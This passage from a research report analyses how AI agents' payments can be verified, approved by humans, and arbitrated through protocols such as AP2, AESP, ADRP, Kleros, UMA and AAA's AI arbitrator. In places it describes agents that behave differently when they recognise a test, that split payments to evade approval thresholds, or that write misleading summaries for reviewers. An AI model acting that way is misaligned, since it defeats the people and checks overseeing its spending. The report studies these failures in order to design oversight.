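Hidden tests help when no database contains the right answers. The client could confirm 200 customers' addresses by telephone, then include those records in the source file without marking which ones they are. Before work starts, the client publishes a hash of the answers so that it cannot change them later. After the provider submits the list, the client reveals the answers and software counts the errors. If the hidden records are typical of the list, a threshold of nine gives the same chances of failure as it does with the random sample.

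The provider must trust the client more with hidden tests than with random ones, because it agrees to answers it has not seen. The hash prevents the client from changing an answer later, but the client can still choose an unfair one at the start. A neutral party could check the answers beforehand, at some extra cost. The client also needs fresh records for each job, since a provider that receives the same records twice may guess which ones are tests.

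Testing only the output can also miss a cheaper substitute. A client may pay for work by an expensive language model and receive work by a cheap one that happens to pass the test. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* warns that networks relying on subjective quality scores are open to this kind of downgrade. A notarised transcript can help by showing which model's service the provider called.

TessIndex's certification of agents has a related weakness. An agent's creator chooses from a library of tests, and the agent then performs a dummy task inside trusted hardware. An agent that recognises the dummy task could take more care over it than over later paid work. Goenka and colleagues include fake capability claims among the attacks they have yet to investigate.

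## When should a human approve a payment or decide a dispute?

Human review costs more than most agent payments are worth, so designers try to reserve it for unusual payments and disputes. They need a rule that picks out those cases and a default for when the reviewer doesn't answer.

### Spending limits that a person signs in advance

The simplest safeguard is a spending limit, such as $50 a payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) turns such limits into signed records, called mandates, which sellers and payment companies can check before they accept an agent's order. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms backed the launch, including Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase. The protocol began with intent, cart and payment mandates, but version 0.2 has only a checkout mandate, for what the agent buys, and a payment mandate, for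 how it pays. According to AP2's website, standardisation will continue in working groups of FIDO, an industry association for authentication standards.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to use the mandates. If a person is present for the purchase, they see the finished order and sign "closed" mandates for that order alone. If they will be absent, they sign "open" mandates beforehand, which limit what the agent may buy. The agent later chooses an order, signs closed mandates for it with its own key, and presents them with the open ones. The seller's software checks that the order falls within the limits.

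For the mailing list, an employee of the client company could approve the provider's $400 offer when it arrives. Or the employee could sign an open mandate a week earlier that lets the agent spend up to $500 with any of three named providers. The open mandate avoids interrupting the employee, but the agent then chooses the provider and agrees to the wording of the order without human review.

A language model runs the buying agent, so the specification treats that agent as a potential attacker. It requires the screen where a person signs and the software that checks the mandates to run on ordinary code. It also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

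AP2's *Payment Mandate* page lists the limits a person can set, including a range of amounts for each payment, a list of permitted sellers, a range of dates and, for repeated purchases, a total budget. The budget works only if somebody adds up the earlier payments made under the same mandate. The page defines the per-payment maximum as a whole number of cents, but its example gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. Software that confused the two units would set the limit a hundred times too high or too low.

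In the mailing list dispute, signed mandates could show what the agent was allowed to spend, but not how many bad addresses are too many. AP2 does not cover dispute resolution or delegation from one buying agent to another.

### A review queue with a 30-minute deadline

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol that lets an agent make a payment without its principal's approval if the payment passes eight checks. The checks cover the amount, the time of day, the recipient, the blockchain, the payment method, whether this is the agent's first payment under the policy, the balance left afterwards, and running totals for the day, week and month. A payment that fails goes into a review queue on the principal's phone, with the reason and an urgency level. The principal can approve, reject or change it. If the principal doesn't respond before the deadline, which is 30 minutes by default, the request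 expires and the agent can't make the payment.

Refusal is a reasonable default at this stage because nobody has done any work yet. If the employee was asleep when the request for the $400 list arrived, the agent can ask again in the morning. Missing a deadline in an escrow dispute is more serious because the money may go to a party that hasn't earned it.

AESP also protects the limits. For example, the principal must confirm a budget increase with a fingerprint or face scan. The principal can also freeze an agent at any time, which stops new signatures but can't recall money the agent has already put into escrow.

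These protections depend on Wang's assumption that the agent can reach its signing keys only through the software that runs the checks. Wang has published the code with 208 software tests, but no results yet on how well it stops attacks. Wang aims to block at least 90% of unauthorised payments automatically while blocking or referring no more than 5% of legitimate ones. However, the published procedure can only approve a payment or refer it to a person, so a principal who approves every referral would let through every payment that failed the checks.

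Wang acknowledges this risk and gives the example of an attacker who triggers 50 review requests in 30 minutes, which would leave 36 seconds for each one. AESP doesn't yet limit the number of requests.

### How carefully people read approval requests

The best data on approval habits come from coding agents, which ask for permission to run commands on a computer rather than to spend money. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier company post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, which suggests that they think harder about one large decision than about a stream of small ones.

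Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped a clearly dangerous command into one permission request. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a language model that checks each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

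People may be more careful with their own money than the testers were in an artificial environment where no dangerous command ever ran. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

The classifier makes mistakes too. In the earlier post, Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A payment classifier could make the same mistake by treating "get the list ready for mailing" as permission to spend $400. Anthropic says the classifier should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

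Many users also turn approval requests off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users do this more often but also interrupt the agent more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user switched off the prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Since these are all reports of failures, they can't show how often careless approval causes harm.

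*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A system that relaxes an agent's limits after a long run of approvals would therefore do so even if the principal had stopped reading the requests. Wang mentions thresholds that learn from approval patterns as a possible improvement to AESP, but they would have this problem.

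Limits that people write in advance may work even less well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) put participants through a simulated day of 18 agent actions. In the first randomised sample of 94 people, those who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action. Only 16 people wrote rules, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 40 points. Eighteen actions are also too few to produce the fatigue that Anthropic observed after 50 requests.

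Whether review is worth the money depends on how attentive the reviewer is. As a rough calculation, suppose that one payment request in a hundred is bad and that a minute of review costs 50 cents. If the reviewer catches 80% of bad requests, review pays for itself on payments above about $63. At the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's study, the threshold is about $368, and at 5% it is $1,000. Reviewing the $400 list could therefore be worthwhile when the employee is alert but a waste of money when the same employee is tired. The 1% and 50-cent figures are guesses, and nobody has shown that the catch rates for commands also apply to payments.

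A good approval system would therefore ask rarely and show the reviewer the facts that matter. For the mailing list, it could show that the company has never used this provider and that the order contains no error limit. Those facts should come from ordinary software that reads the order, because a compromised agent could write a harmless-looking summary. The Singapore Consensus describes research at Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks. AESP's recommended setup takes a payment's recipient and amount from the data awaiting signature rather than from the agent's description.

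### When a human arbitrator is worth the cost

Once the parties are in dispute, the choice is usually between an AI judge and a more expensive human. Let V be the amount that a wrong ruling would send to the wrong party, a the AI judge's error rate, and h the human's. Let C be the extra cost of using the human, including the cost of delay. The average loss from mistakes is aV with the AI judge and hV with the human, who also costs C more. The human is worth the cost if

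aV > hV + C

which, if a is larger than h, is the same as

V > C / (a − h).

Suppose the human judge costs $30 more than the AI judge, which would cover an hour's work at the wage assumed earlier, or a shorter review plus some cost of delay. If the AI errs in 10% of cases and the human in 4%, the escalation threshold is $30/(0.10 − 0.04), or $500. The table shows how the threshold changes with other error rates. These inputs are all illustrative, not taken from measurements of disputes between agents.

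| Situation | AI error rate | Human error rate | Human worth the cost above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dispute, rested human | 10% | 4% | $500 |
| Ordinary dispute, overloaded human | 10% | 8% | $1,500 |
| AI panel disagrees, rested human | 35% | 15% | $150 |
| Human no more accurate than the AI | 10% | 10% | Never |

The threshold depends on the difference between the human's and the AI panel's error rates, so a human can be worth more on hard cases even while making more mistakes on them. In the third row, the human errs nearly four times as often as in the first, but the threshold falls from $500 to $150 because the AI panel's error rate rises by more percentage points than the human's.

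The parties could therefore ask an AI panel first and pay for a human only if its members disagree. Suppose that panels split in 20% of disputes, that those disputes have the error rates in the third row, and that the overall rates remain 10% and 4%. For $400 disputes, sending every case to a human would avoid an average of $24 of misdirected money per dispute, at a cost of $30. Sending only the split cases would avoid $16 and cost $6, averaged over all disputes. The second arrangement is better, but only if disagreement among AI judges indicates a higher risk of error.

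V is the amount in dispute, which may be much smaller than the price. If both sides accept that the provider did most of the work and disagree only about a $24 refund, V is $24. An hour of human time would cost more than the refund, even if the human never made a mistake.

Delay can raise the threshold. At an interest rate of 10% a year, tying up $400 for an extra day costs only about 11 cents. But a delay can make the client miss its mailing date or prevent the provider from taking another job. If these costs come to 1% of the amount in dispute, on top of the $30, the threshold in the first row rises from $500 to $600.

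The formula counts a misdirected $400 as a $400 loss, even though one party gains what the other loses. This is reasonable for a platform that wants its rulings to be right, because wrong ones reward poor work and unfounded complaints. A party that expects to benefit from mistakes would count the loss differently. The parties should therefore agree on the threshold before the job starts, when neither knows which side it will be on.

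### Why the amount alone is a poor trigger

An agent or a provider can stay below a threshold by splitting a job. If payments above $100 need approval, a compromised client agent could order the $400 list as ten lists of 1,000 records at $40 each. A provider that does better before AI judges could offer a large job in small parts, so that no dispute reaches a human. Agents can also split purchases innocently, because they often buy the same cheap thing many times.

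A cumulative limit adds up payments over a period, so it catches a large payment split into smaller ones. AESP keeps totals for the past 24 hours, the past seven days and the calendar month. It checks the total and sets aside the new amount in a single step, so two requests that arrive together can't both use the last $100 of the budget. A sub-agent's spending also counts towards its parent's limits, so an agent can't gain a larger budget by creating sub-agents.

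AESP's limits still leave some gaps. It keeps separate totals for each token on each blockchain, so a $500 daily limit on each of three stablecoins permits $1,500 a day. An agent with several policies can make any payment that at least one of them permits, so a careless policy can undo a strict one. A hijacked agent can also spend the whole daily budget within seconds of its permitted hours starting. Wang's planned tests include about 50 requests that each pass all eight checks but belong to an unauthorised pattern of this kind.

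In disputes, a cumulative rule should add up related jobs between the same two principals rather than between addresses, because an agent can create new addresses at will. If ten $40 jobs use the same template and lead to the same complaint, an arbitrator should treat them as one dispute over $400. This would also help a client whose individual claims are too small to pursue.

The harm can also exceed the price. If each letter costs $1 to print and post, the company wastes $600 on the 600 bad addresses, more than it paid for the list. A leak of the 10,000 customer records could cost far more. A human arbitrator can do little about either loss, because the escrow holds only $400. The risk of large losses beyond the price is therefore a stronger reason for human approval beforehand, when a person can still refuse to hand over the records, than for human arbitration afterward. *Let the Agent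 Do It?* suggests extra confirmation for requests whose consequences are hard to reverse, which would cover sending customer data to an unfamiliar provider even if the job cost $5.

A small dispute may still warrant a human arbitrator if later arbitrators will follow the ruling. Suppose a popular order template contains the words "addresses corrected", and the first ruling on what they mean guides 50 later disputes over $400 each. A mistake in that ruling could then affect $20,000, well above any threshold in the table.

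A human could also decide any case in which the AI judge reports less than, say, 80% confidence. This works only if the judge tends to report lower confidence when it is wrong. If it reported 95% confidence in nearly every ruling, humans would review few of its mistakes.

### Reviewer capacity and random audits

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and argues that asking people for more reviews can make those reviews worse. Its results come from modelling on scored agent actions, with no human subjects, but they are consistent with the decline that Anthropic measured.

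The same problem can arise in arbitration. Suppose that an arbitrator errs in 4% of cases when deciding eight disputes a day and in 8% when deciding sixteen, while an AI judge errs in 10%. If each dispute involves $1,000, the arbitrator prevents $480 a day more in misdirected payments than the AI judge would by hearing eight, but only $320 more by hearing sixteen. The platform would do better to leave the other eight to the AI judge.

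When there are more disputes than the human arbitrators can hear, the platform should send them the ones in which a human makes the most difference. That difference is the amount in dispute multiplied by the gap between AI and human error rates. With the rates in the table, it is $80 for a $400 dispute that has split an AI panel and $60 for an ordinary $1,000 dispute, so the smaller dispute should go first.

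To apply these formulas, a platform needs to know how often its AI judges are wrong. It can estimate this by sending a random sample of AI rulings to human reviewers. If the reviewers find mistakes in 10% of 200 rulings, the true rate is probably between about 6% and 14%. At $30 per review, the audit would cost $6,000, which a busy platform could afford but a new one might not. The sample should include small disputes and unanimous rulings, because humans otherwise never see these.

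The reviewers also make mistakes. If the AI judge errs in 10% of cases and the reviewers independently err in 4%, they will disagree in about 13%. A platform that treated every disagreement as an AI error would overestimate the AI's error rate and send too many cases to humans. A second reviewer who hasn't seen either ruling could settle the disagreements.

Random checks also make splitting less useful. If a person examines 5% of all jobs, a single $400 job has a 5% chance of being checked, but splitting it into ten parts raises the chance that at least one is checked to about 40%. A check before the escrow pays out can stop the payment. A later audit usually can't recover the money, though it can reveal a pattern and lead the platform to lower the threshold.

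### ADRP's two routes and three tiers

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) combines many of these elements in a single set of rules, the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardises internet protocols. It has one author, from the company SwarmSync.AI, and is not an adopted standard. The September 2026 version covers only disputes between businesses in the United States and expires in March 2027 unless Stone replaces it.

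Before its agents start trading, each principal signs an Arbitration Mandate that names a pool of arbitrators, the governing law, a fee schedule and a default for missed deadlines. The mandate is Stone's own extension to AP2. An agent that detects a problem can only flag it, and the principal, or a delegate such as its compliance team, must file the dispute.

ADRP sends the dispute either to code or to arbitrators. Code decides whether the signed records are intact, whether an agent exceeded its order, whether its authorisation had expired, whether the timestamps are in order, and whether outside data contradicts the record. Arbitrators decide disputes about quality, unclear orders, fitness for purpose and late delivery, although code can settle a dispute about late delivery if the order states a deadline. The software must check the label on each complaint, so that a party can't present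 a disagreement about quality as a dispute about whether the records are intact.

The rules for disputes that need arbitrators then depend on the job's tier. Jobs in the lowest tier, L1, settle at once and allow no disputes. The other two tiers have the following rules.

| Rule | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrators | Panel of AI judges | Panel of humans, with optional legal review |
| Job value | Up to $1,000 | No limit |
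| Time to object | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Filing fee | 10% of job value, from $1 to $100 | 10% of job value, from $50 to $1,000 |
| Time for a ruling | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 48 hours |
| Escrow hold | 7 days | 21 days |

An L2 job worth more than $1,000 moves to L3 automatically. Stone doesn't derive this ceiling from error rates or costs. It would make sense if a human ruling cost $30 more than an AI ruling and were wrong three percentage points less often. The ceiling applies to each transaction separately, and ADRP has no rule for adding up related transactions, so a provider could keep a $3,000 job before AI judges by splitting it into three $1,000 transactions.

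Stone lists the calibration of the tiers as an open question for a 90-day trial, which would test whether principals file disputes over more than 5% or fewer than 0.05% of jobs. Those rates would show whether the fees discourage complaints, but not whether AI panels are accurate enough for a $900 dispute. The draft also recommends that an independent panel periodically audit a random sample of rulings to guard against collusion. These audits would be a better basis for the ceiling than filing rates.

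The arbitrators' pay may also be too low for human panels. They receive 2% of the job's value, with a minimum of 50 cents, from the losing party's escrow. For a $1,500 job, that is $30, or $10 each for a panel of three. Forfeited filing fees may add to the pool's income, but the draft doesn't guarantee this. The draft also requires no deposit from the provider, so it's unclear where their pay would come from if the provider lost.

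### The $400 job under ADRP

Suppose both companies use ADRP and the mailing list is an L2 job. The client agent finds the 600 bad addresses and raises a flag. Someone at the client company then has 72 hours to file a dispute. If no one does, the work counts as approved and the provider gets paid. So a person, or at least the company's delegate, has to act in every dispute, however small. Five minutes of an employee's time would cost $2.50 at the wage assumed earlier, so few companies would bother to dispute a $4 job.

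Code would decide a claim that the agent had exceeded a $50 limit. A complaint about the addresses goes to arbitrators, because the order contains no test for accuracy. The job is worth less than $1,000, so an AI panel hears it. An AI panel would hear the complaint even if the company had marked the order "human review required", because ADRP sends orders with that label to L2 arbitration, and the L2 pool consists of AI panels.

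The company pays a $40 filing fee, and a verifiable random process selects the arbitrators. The draft's table gives the panel's size as "3 of 5" in one row and as three in another. The panel has four hours to release the money, refund it or split it.

Stone's worked example suggests how a split would affect the fee. An agent books a $250 hotel room in the wrong Portland because the order didn't name the state. The panel returns $175 to the buyer and gives $75 to the seller. It treats the buyer as a losing party with a reasonable complaint, so the buyer forfeits half of its $25 filing fee.

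If the panel treated the mailing list the same way and awarded the company a $24 refund, the company would forfeit $20 of its $40 filing fee and be $4 ahead. If it also had to pay the arbitrators' 2% ($8), it would be $4 worse off than if it had never complained. Claiming only $24 from the start would not reduce the filing fee, because ADRP bases the fee on the value of the job.

Either side can appeal within 12 hours for a fee of $60, one and a half times the original fee. Five arbitrators from a different part of the pool then hear the case, and at least four must agree. Their ruling is final, but the draft doesn't specify what happens if they split three to two. If the winner of an appeal gets the fee back and the loser forfeits all of it, the client would gain on average by appealing for the remaining $376 when its chance of winning is above about 14%. The provider, appealing to recover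 $24, would need a chance above about 71%.

AI judges also appear to decide the L2 appeal, so no human arbitrator would hear the $400 dispute at any stage. ADRP makes no exception for a divided panel. With the illustrative error rates above, however, a human would be worth the cost whenever the panel splits on a dispute of more than $150.

The draft is inconsistent about what happens if the panel misses its four-hour deadline. The buyer gets a refund according to the table, but the text recommends that the escrow keep the money and a new panel take over, unless the parties have agreed on another default. In the April version, Stone required a refund in both places, so the table entry is probably left over from that version.

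For the mailing list, the contradiction could decide who gets the $400. Under the table's rule, a client that expected to lose would benefit if the arbitration service went offline for four hours, and might try to cause the outage. Stone cites this danger as the reason to hold the money instead. But each company signs its own Arbitration Mandate, and ADRP has no rule for two mandates with different defaults. The client's mandate could specify a refund and the provider's a release, so the two companies would need to agree on one default before the client funds the job.

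## How do human arbitrators decide, and how well?

Paying a human to settle a dispute makes sense only if the human would decide it better than an AI judge, by enough to justify the extra cost. Existing systems use human judgement in different ways. Kleros pays randomly drawn jurors, the betting site Polymarket relies on a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency, and the American Arbitration Association has a professional arbitrator review awards that an AI system drafts.

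### How a Kleros jury reaches a ruling

Kleros is a court system run by smart contracts on Ethereum. *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) illustrates it with a case much like the mailing list one, in which a French entrepreneur refuses to pay a Guatemalan programmer for a website she considers poor. The parties have to choose Kleros before a dispute arises, through an escrow contract that names it as arbitrator and specifies a court, the number of jurors and the possible rulings.

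People volunteer as Kleros jurors by staking its token, PNK, in a court that suits their skills. When a dispute arrives, the contract draws jurors at random in proportion to their stakes, so someone with a tenth of the staked tokens has a 10% chance of each seat. The same juror can get several seats in a case, with a vote for each. The stake identifies an address rather than a person. Lesaege and colleagues planned for some courts to admit only people on a register of verified humans and give each of them one vote. *Accord* (2026), a proposal for a similar court on the Solana blockchain, uses stakes only for the draw and gives every juror an equal vote.

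Suppose the client in the $400 job takes its complaint to a court with three jurors. Each juror reads the order, the delivered file, both sides' arguments and the court's written policy. Each juror then submits a hash of their vote combined with a secret random number, so that the others can't see the vote and copy it. After voting closes, the jurors reveal their votes and the contract checks them against the hashes. The option with the most votes wins.

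Jurors can choose only from the rulings listed in the contract, so they can award a $24 refund for the 600 bad addresses only if the parties listed it. But if the parties list several refunds, a ruling can win without a majority. If three of seven jurors vote to pay the provider in full, two for a $24 refund and two for a $50 refund, the provider gets the whole $400, even though four of the seven voted for a refund.

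A juror who votes for the losing side forfeits a deposit, which is a fixed share of the court's minimum stake. The jurors who voted for the winning side share the fees and the forfeited deposits. After an appeal, the final ruling determines who gains and loses in every earlier round as well.

### Why jurors vote for the likely winner

The contract has no record of the right answer, so it can pay jurors only for agreeing with the final ruling. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. People chose it because they expected others to choose it, not because it was better than other places. Kleros applies the same reasoning to honesty, in that each juror should vote honestly because they expect the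 others to do so.

A juror who disagrees with the ruling she expects has a financial reason to vote for it anyway. Suppose that each of three jurors earns a $5 fee and risks a $10 deposit. One of them thinks the client should win but gives the provider a 70% chance of prevailing in the end, and she expects her two colleagues to vote for opposite sides. If she picks the winning side, she shares $25 (three fees and one forfeited deposit) equally with one colleague and receives $12.50. Voting for the provider gains her $5.75 on average, while voting for the client loses her $3.25, so she expects to be $9 worse off if she votes for the side she thinks should win.

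Lesaege and colleagues similarly conclude that a juror who believes the votes in her round won't affect the final ruling does best by voting for the outcome most likely to win. They argue that this leads to honest voting because jurors expect someone to appeal a bad ruling.

The way jurors share the money can also reward dissent. Suppose both colleagues are certain to back the provider, but the juror gives the client a 30% chance of winning on appeal. If she alone backs the client and the client wins, she collects all three fees and both forfeited deposits, or $35. On average, she gains $3.50 by backing the client and only 50 cents by backing the provider. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect. The effect helps only if a later jury has a reasonable chance of agreeing with her.

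In *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, someone working for the Ethereum Foundation describes a juror who has a good argument that the others haven't heard. The argument might change their minds, but the rewards encourage the juror to vote as the others probably will without hearing it. A critique in the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros* adds that jurors may simply converge on the easiest answer. In the mailing list dispute, jurors could easily conclude that the provider wins because the order set no error limit. Finding out what error rate a mailing company would normally accept takes more work, and a juror who does it has to hope that the others did too.

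Kleros replied, also through the Cyberjustice Laboratory, that deposits and appeals make careless voting lose money on average. Whether they do depends on how predictable the court is. Let f be the fee per juror, D the deposit, e the cost of a juror's effort and M the number of jurors. A careful juror matches the final ruling with probability p, and a lazy one, who votes without reading the evidence, matches it with probability t. If all the other jurors are careful, the model of Lesaege and colleagues gives these average gains:

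Careful juror: (f + D)(1 − (1 − p)ᴹ) − D − e

Lazy juror: (f + D)(t/p)(1 − (1 − p)ᴹ) − D

For illustration, the table assumes three jurors, a $5 fee, $2 of effort and a careful juror who matches the final ruling 80% of the time.

| Juror | Average gain with a $10 deposit | Average gain with a $20 deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | $2.88 | $2.80 |
| Lazy, matches the ruling 50% of the time | −$0.70 | −$4.50 |
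| Lazy, matches the ruling 70% of the time | $3.02 | $1.70 |

A juror who guesses at random loses money, as Kleros claims. But if the court sides with providers in 70% of cases, a juror with a $10 deposit can vote for the provider every time and earn slightly more than a careful juror. Doubling the deposit makes careful work the better choice again, but it also increases what an honest juror can lose in a difficult case, where even careful people disagree. In its 2026 project update, Kleros describes research into deposits that shrink when a case is unclear.

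The preceding discussion concerns jurors' incentives, not their accuracy. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) compares juries with an arbiter who tosses a coin, because unpaid jurors might as well toss one too. The paper calls Kleros promising but notes that nobody had measured its error rate, so whether its jurors converge on the truth "remains conjecture".

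### Appeals and the court's record

Each appeal goes to twice as many jurors as the previous round, plus one, so a case that starts with three jurors has seven on the first appeal and fifteen on the second. At $5 a juror, the three rounds cost $15, $35 and $75. The total of $125 is nearly a third of the mailing list's price.

The escrow contract determines who pays for an appeal. Under one set of rules, the party that appeals pays and doesn't get the money back, even if it wins. Under another, both sides must fund the appeal, and a side that fails to pay loses without a hearing. Outsiders can pay on a party's behalf in return for a share of the other side's stake if that party wins. An agent using the second set of rules therefore has to watch for appeals and keep money available even after it wins.

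Later appeals may move to a more general court, which has more jurors but less specialised knowledge. Under the highest court's policy, jurors should uphold the earlier ruling if they lack the skills to judge the case and see no evidence of an attack, such as bribery. A low reversal rate would be weak evidence of accuracy, because appeal jurors may have deferred to the first jury without checking its work.

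*Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) reports that Kleros had decided more than 1,500 disputes by early 2023, while Aragon Court, a similar system, had decided fewer than 50. Kleros now tells business customers on its website that it has resolved more than 2,500 cases, typically within days. It also claims that organisations honoured every ruling and that no case went on to a court or regulator. These are the company's own figures, and they measure acceptance rather than accuracy.

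Many of these cases had little to do with paid work. The Kleros update counts 508 disputes in its Curation Court, 235 of them in 2025, about whether entries belong on public lists. Some cases were closer to ordinary commerce: nearly 120 for the Argentine financial company Lemon, nearly 15 consumer complaints in the city of Junín, and three official cases in a pilot that the Supreme Court of Mendoza province supported. These counts don't show what a typical case cost, how often an appeal reversed the first jury, or how often either jury was right.

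Even a court that rules within days would be slow for many agents. The expiry date of an ERC-8183 job would have to allow time for the first hearing and every possible appeal.

### How token holders settle bets on Polymarket

*Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) is a mathematical study of how to pay jurors so that their rulings are better than random. It assumes that jurors care about the result only because it affects their pay. That assumption is reasonable for strangers drawn at random, but it fails when jurors have a separate financial stake in the outcome.

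On Polymarket, people bet on yes-or-no questions about real events. When they disagree about the answer, a service called UMA decides. UMA is an optimistic oracle, which settles questions about facts from outside the blockchain. As in optimistic settlement, a proposed answer stands unless somebody posts a bond and challenges it before a deadline. If the dispute persists, holders of UMA's token vote. Voters are not drawn at random, and their voting power is proportional to their tokens. UMA also fines those who vote with the minority, so its voters have the same reason as Kleros jurors to predict the majority.

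One of the largest disputes of 2026 was over whether Strategy, a company with a large bitcoin reserve, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. It sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May but didn't disclose the sale until 1 June. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) reports that users challenged two proposed "No" answers, which sent the question to a vote lasting 48 to 96 hours. Token holders could vote "No" because the announcement came late, "Yes" because the sale happened in time, or "Too Early" if they thought the rules were too vague.

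Reports of the market's trading volume range from over $60 million to over $85 million. Volume counts a share again each time it changes hands, so it overstates the sum at stake. A "No" share was priced at 99.8 cents before the vote ended, according to Bitcoinist's *Polymarket Users Cry Foul After $85 Million Bet On MicroStrategy's Bitcoin Sale* (2026), so traders had almost no doubt about how the token holders would rule.

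Polymarket held that nothing had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe and that later confirmation didn't count. But Frances (2026), in *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet*, reports that Polymarket added the note containing this rule after the conflict had emerged. The mailing list dispute would be similar if the platform announced, after delivery, that "addresses corrected" had always meant 98% accuracy. The token holders then had to decide both what had happened and whether a rule written that late should apply.

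Such arguments over wording are common. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement satisfied a question about "permanent" peace. When the parties leave a term undefined, adding jurors or tokens can't supply the definition.

### Voters with a stake in the answer

Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* reports a Wall Street Journal analysis of who votes. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes. The newspaper linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the disputed bet in more than 300 disputes over a year, or nearly one in five. UMA's rules allow this.

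These figures show a conflict of interest but don't prove that it changed the results. A voter with a bet may have held very few tokens, and the ten largest wallets may have disagreed with one another. The clearest example of a single voter's influence is from March 2025, when someone with about 25% of UMA's voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million market, according to *Accord*. If everyone votes, a holder with 25% needs just over a third of the remaining votes for a majority. Because voters are fined for siding with the minority, smaller holders who can guess how the large one will vote have a reason to vote the same way.

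A Polymarket spokeswoman told the newspaper that only 0.2% of betting contracts lead to a UMA vote and that the system avoids giving any single party the decision. A spokesman for the foundation behind UMA said that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. The 0.2% figure shows that disputes are rare, but not how well UMA decides them. Polymarket's founder called the process "messy" in March 2026 and promised improvements. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

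Polymarket has since announced a new version of its contracts. The new version can get answers from UMA, Chainlink or other sources, and Polymarket tentatively planned to use it for new markets from 2 November, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). This would let Polymarket send a question about a published price to an automatic data feed. It wouldn't, by itself, stop token holders from voting on their own bets when a question reaches UMA.

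An escrow contract that used UMA to settle the mailing list dispute would face a smaller version of this problem. Most token holders would have no personal interest in a $400 job, but they would also have little reason to study the case. A party that held many tokens could vote on its own case.

### An AI draft with a human signature

The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) use a professional arbitrator instead of a crowd. In November 2025, AAA-ICDR (2025) announced that its AI arbitrator was available for two-party construction disputes that require only documents. Both parties must agree to use it; otherwise, the case follows the traditional procedure.

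After the parties file their documents, the AI system extracts their claims and summarises the case. The parties check that it has represented their submissions correctly. The system then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator can revise or reject before signing and issuing the final version. In the mailing list dispute, the parties' check would let the provider point out if the summary had omitted its argument about the missing error limit. If the summary were accurate but the AI drew a poor conclusion from it, the arbitrator would have to notice the mistake.

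Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, two construction lawyers writing for Law360 (2025), report that the institution trained the system on about 1,400 of its documents-only construction cases. They also note that suitable collections of past cases are hard to find in other fields. The evidence in disputes between agents usually consists of documents too, but construction awards may not help much in deciding how many bad addresses are too many.

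The institution expects the system to reduce time by 20% to 25% and costs by at least 35%. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, puts the cost savings at 35% to 45%. These are the institution's own estimates, and they don't show whether the awards are right. The savings would have to be much larger to help with small payments between agents. A 35% saving on a $1,000 arbitration leaves a bill of $650, which is more than the price of the mailing list.

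### When a signature amounts to a review

The institution's case for its system depends heavily on the arbitrator's independence. Gorer warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. An arbitrator who starts from a finished draft may look for reasons to approve it instead of working through the evidence. Bates and Torres-Fowler expect parties who challenge awards in court to ask whether the arbitrator exercised independent judgement.

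Gorer's warning is based on general behavioural research and includes no measurements of arbitrators. The closest figures so far come from Anthropic's study of coding agents, in which testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands inserted into their approval requests. Arbitrators are trained professionals who handle one case at a time and sign their decisions, so they probably pay more attention than those testers did.

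The value of a signature depends on two rates. Suppose that a fraction a of the AI's drafts reach the wrong result. The arbitrator corrects a fraction c of those and wrongly changes a fraction s of the correct drafts. The error rate after review is

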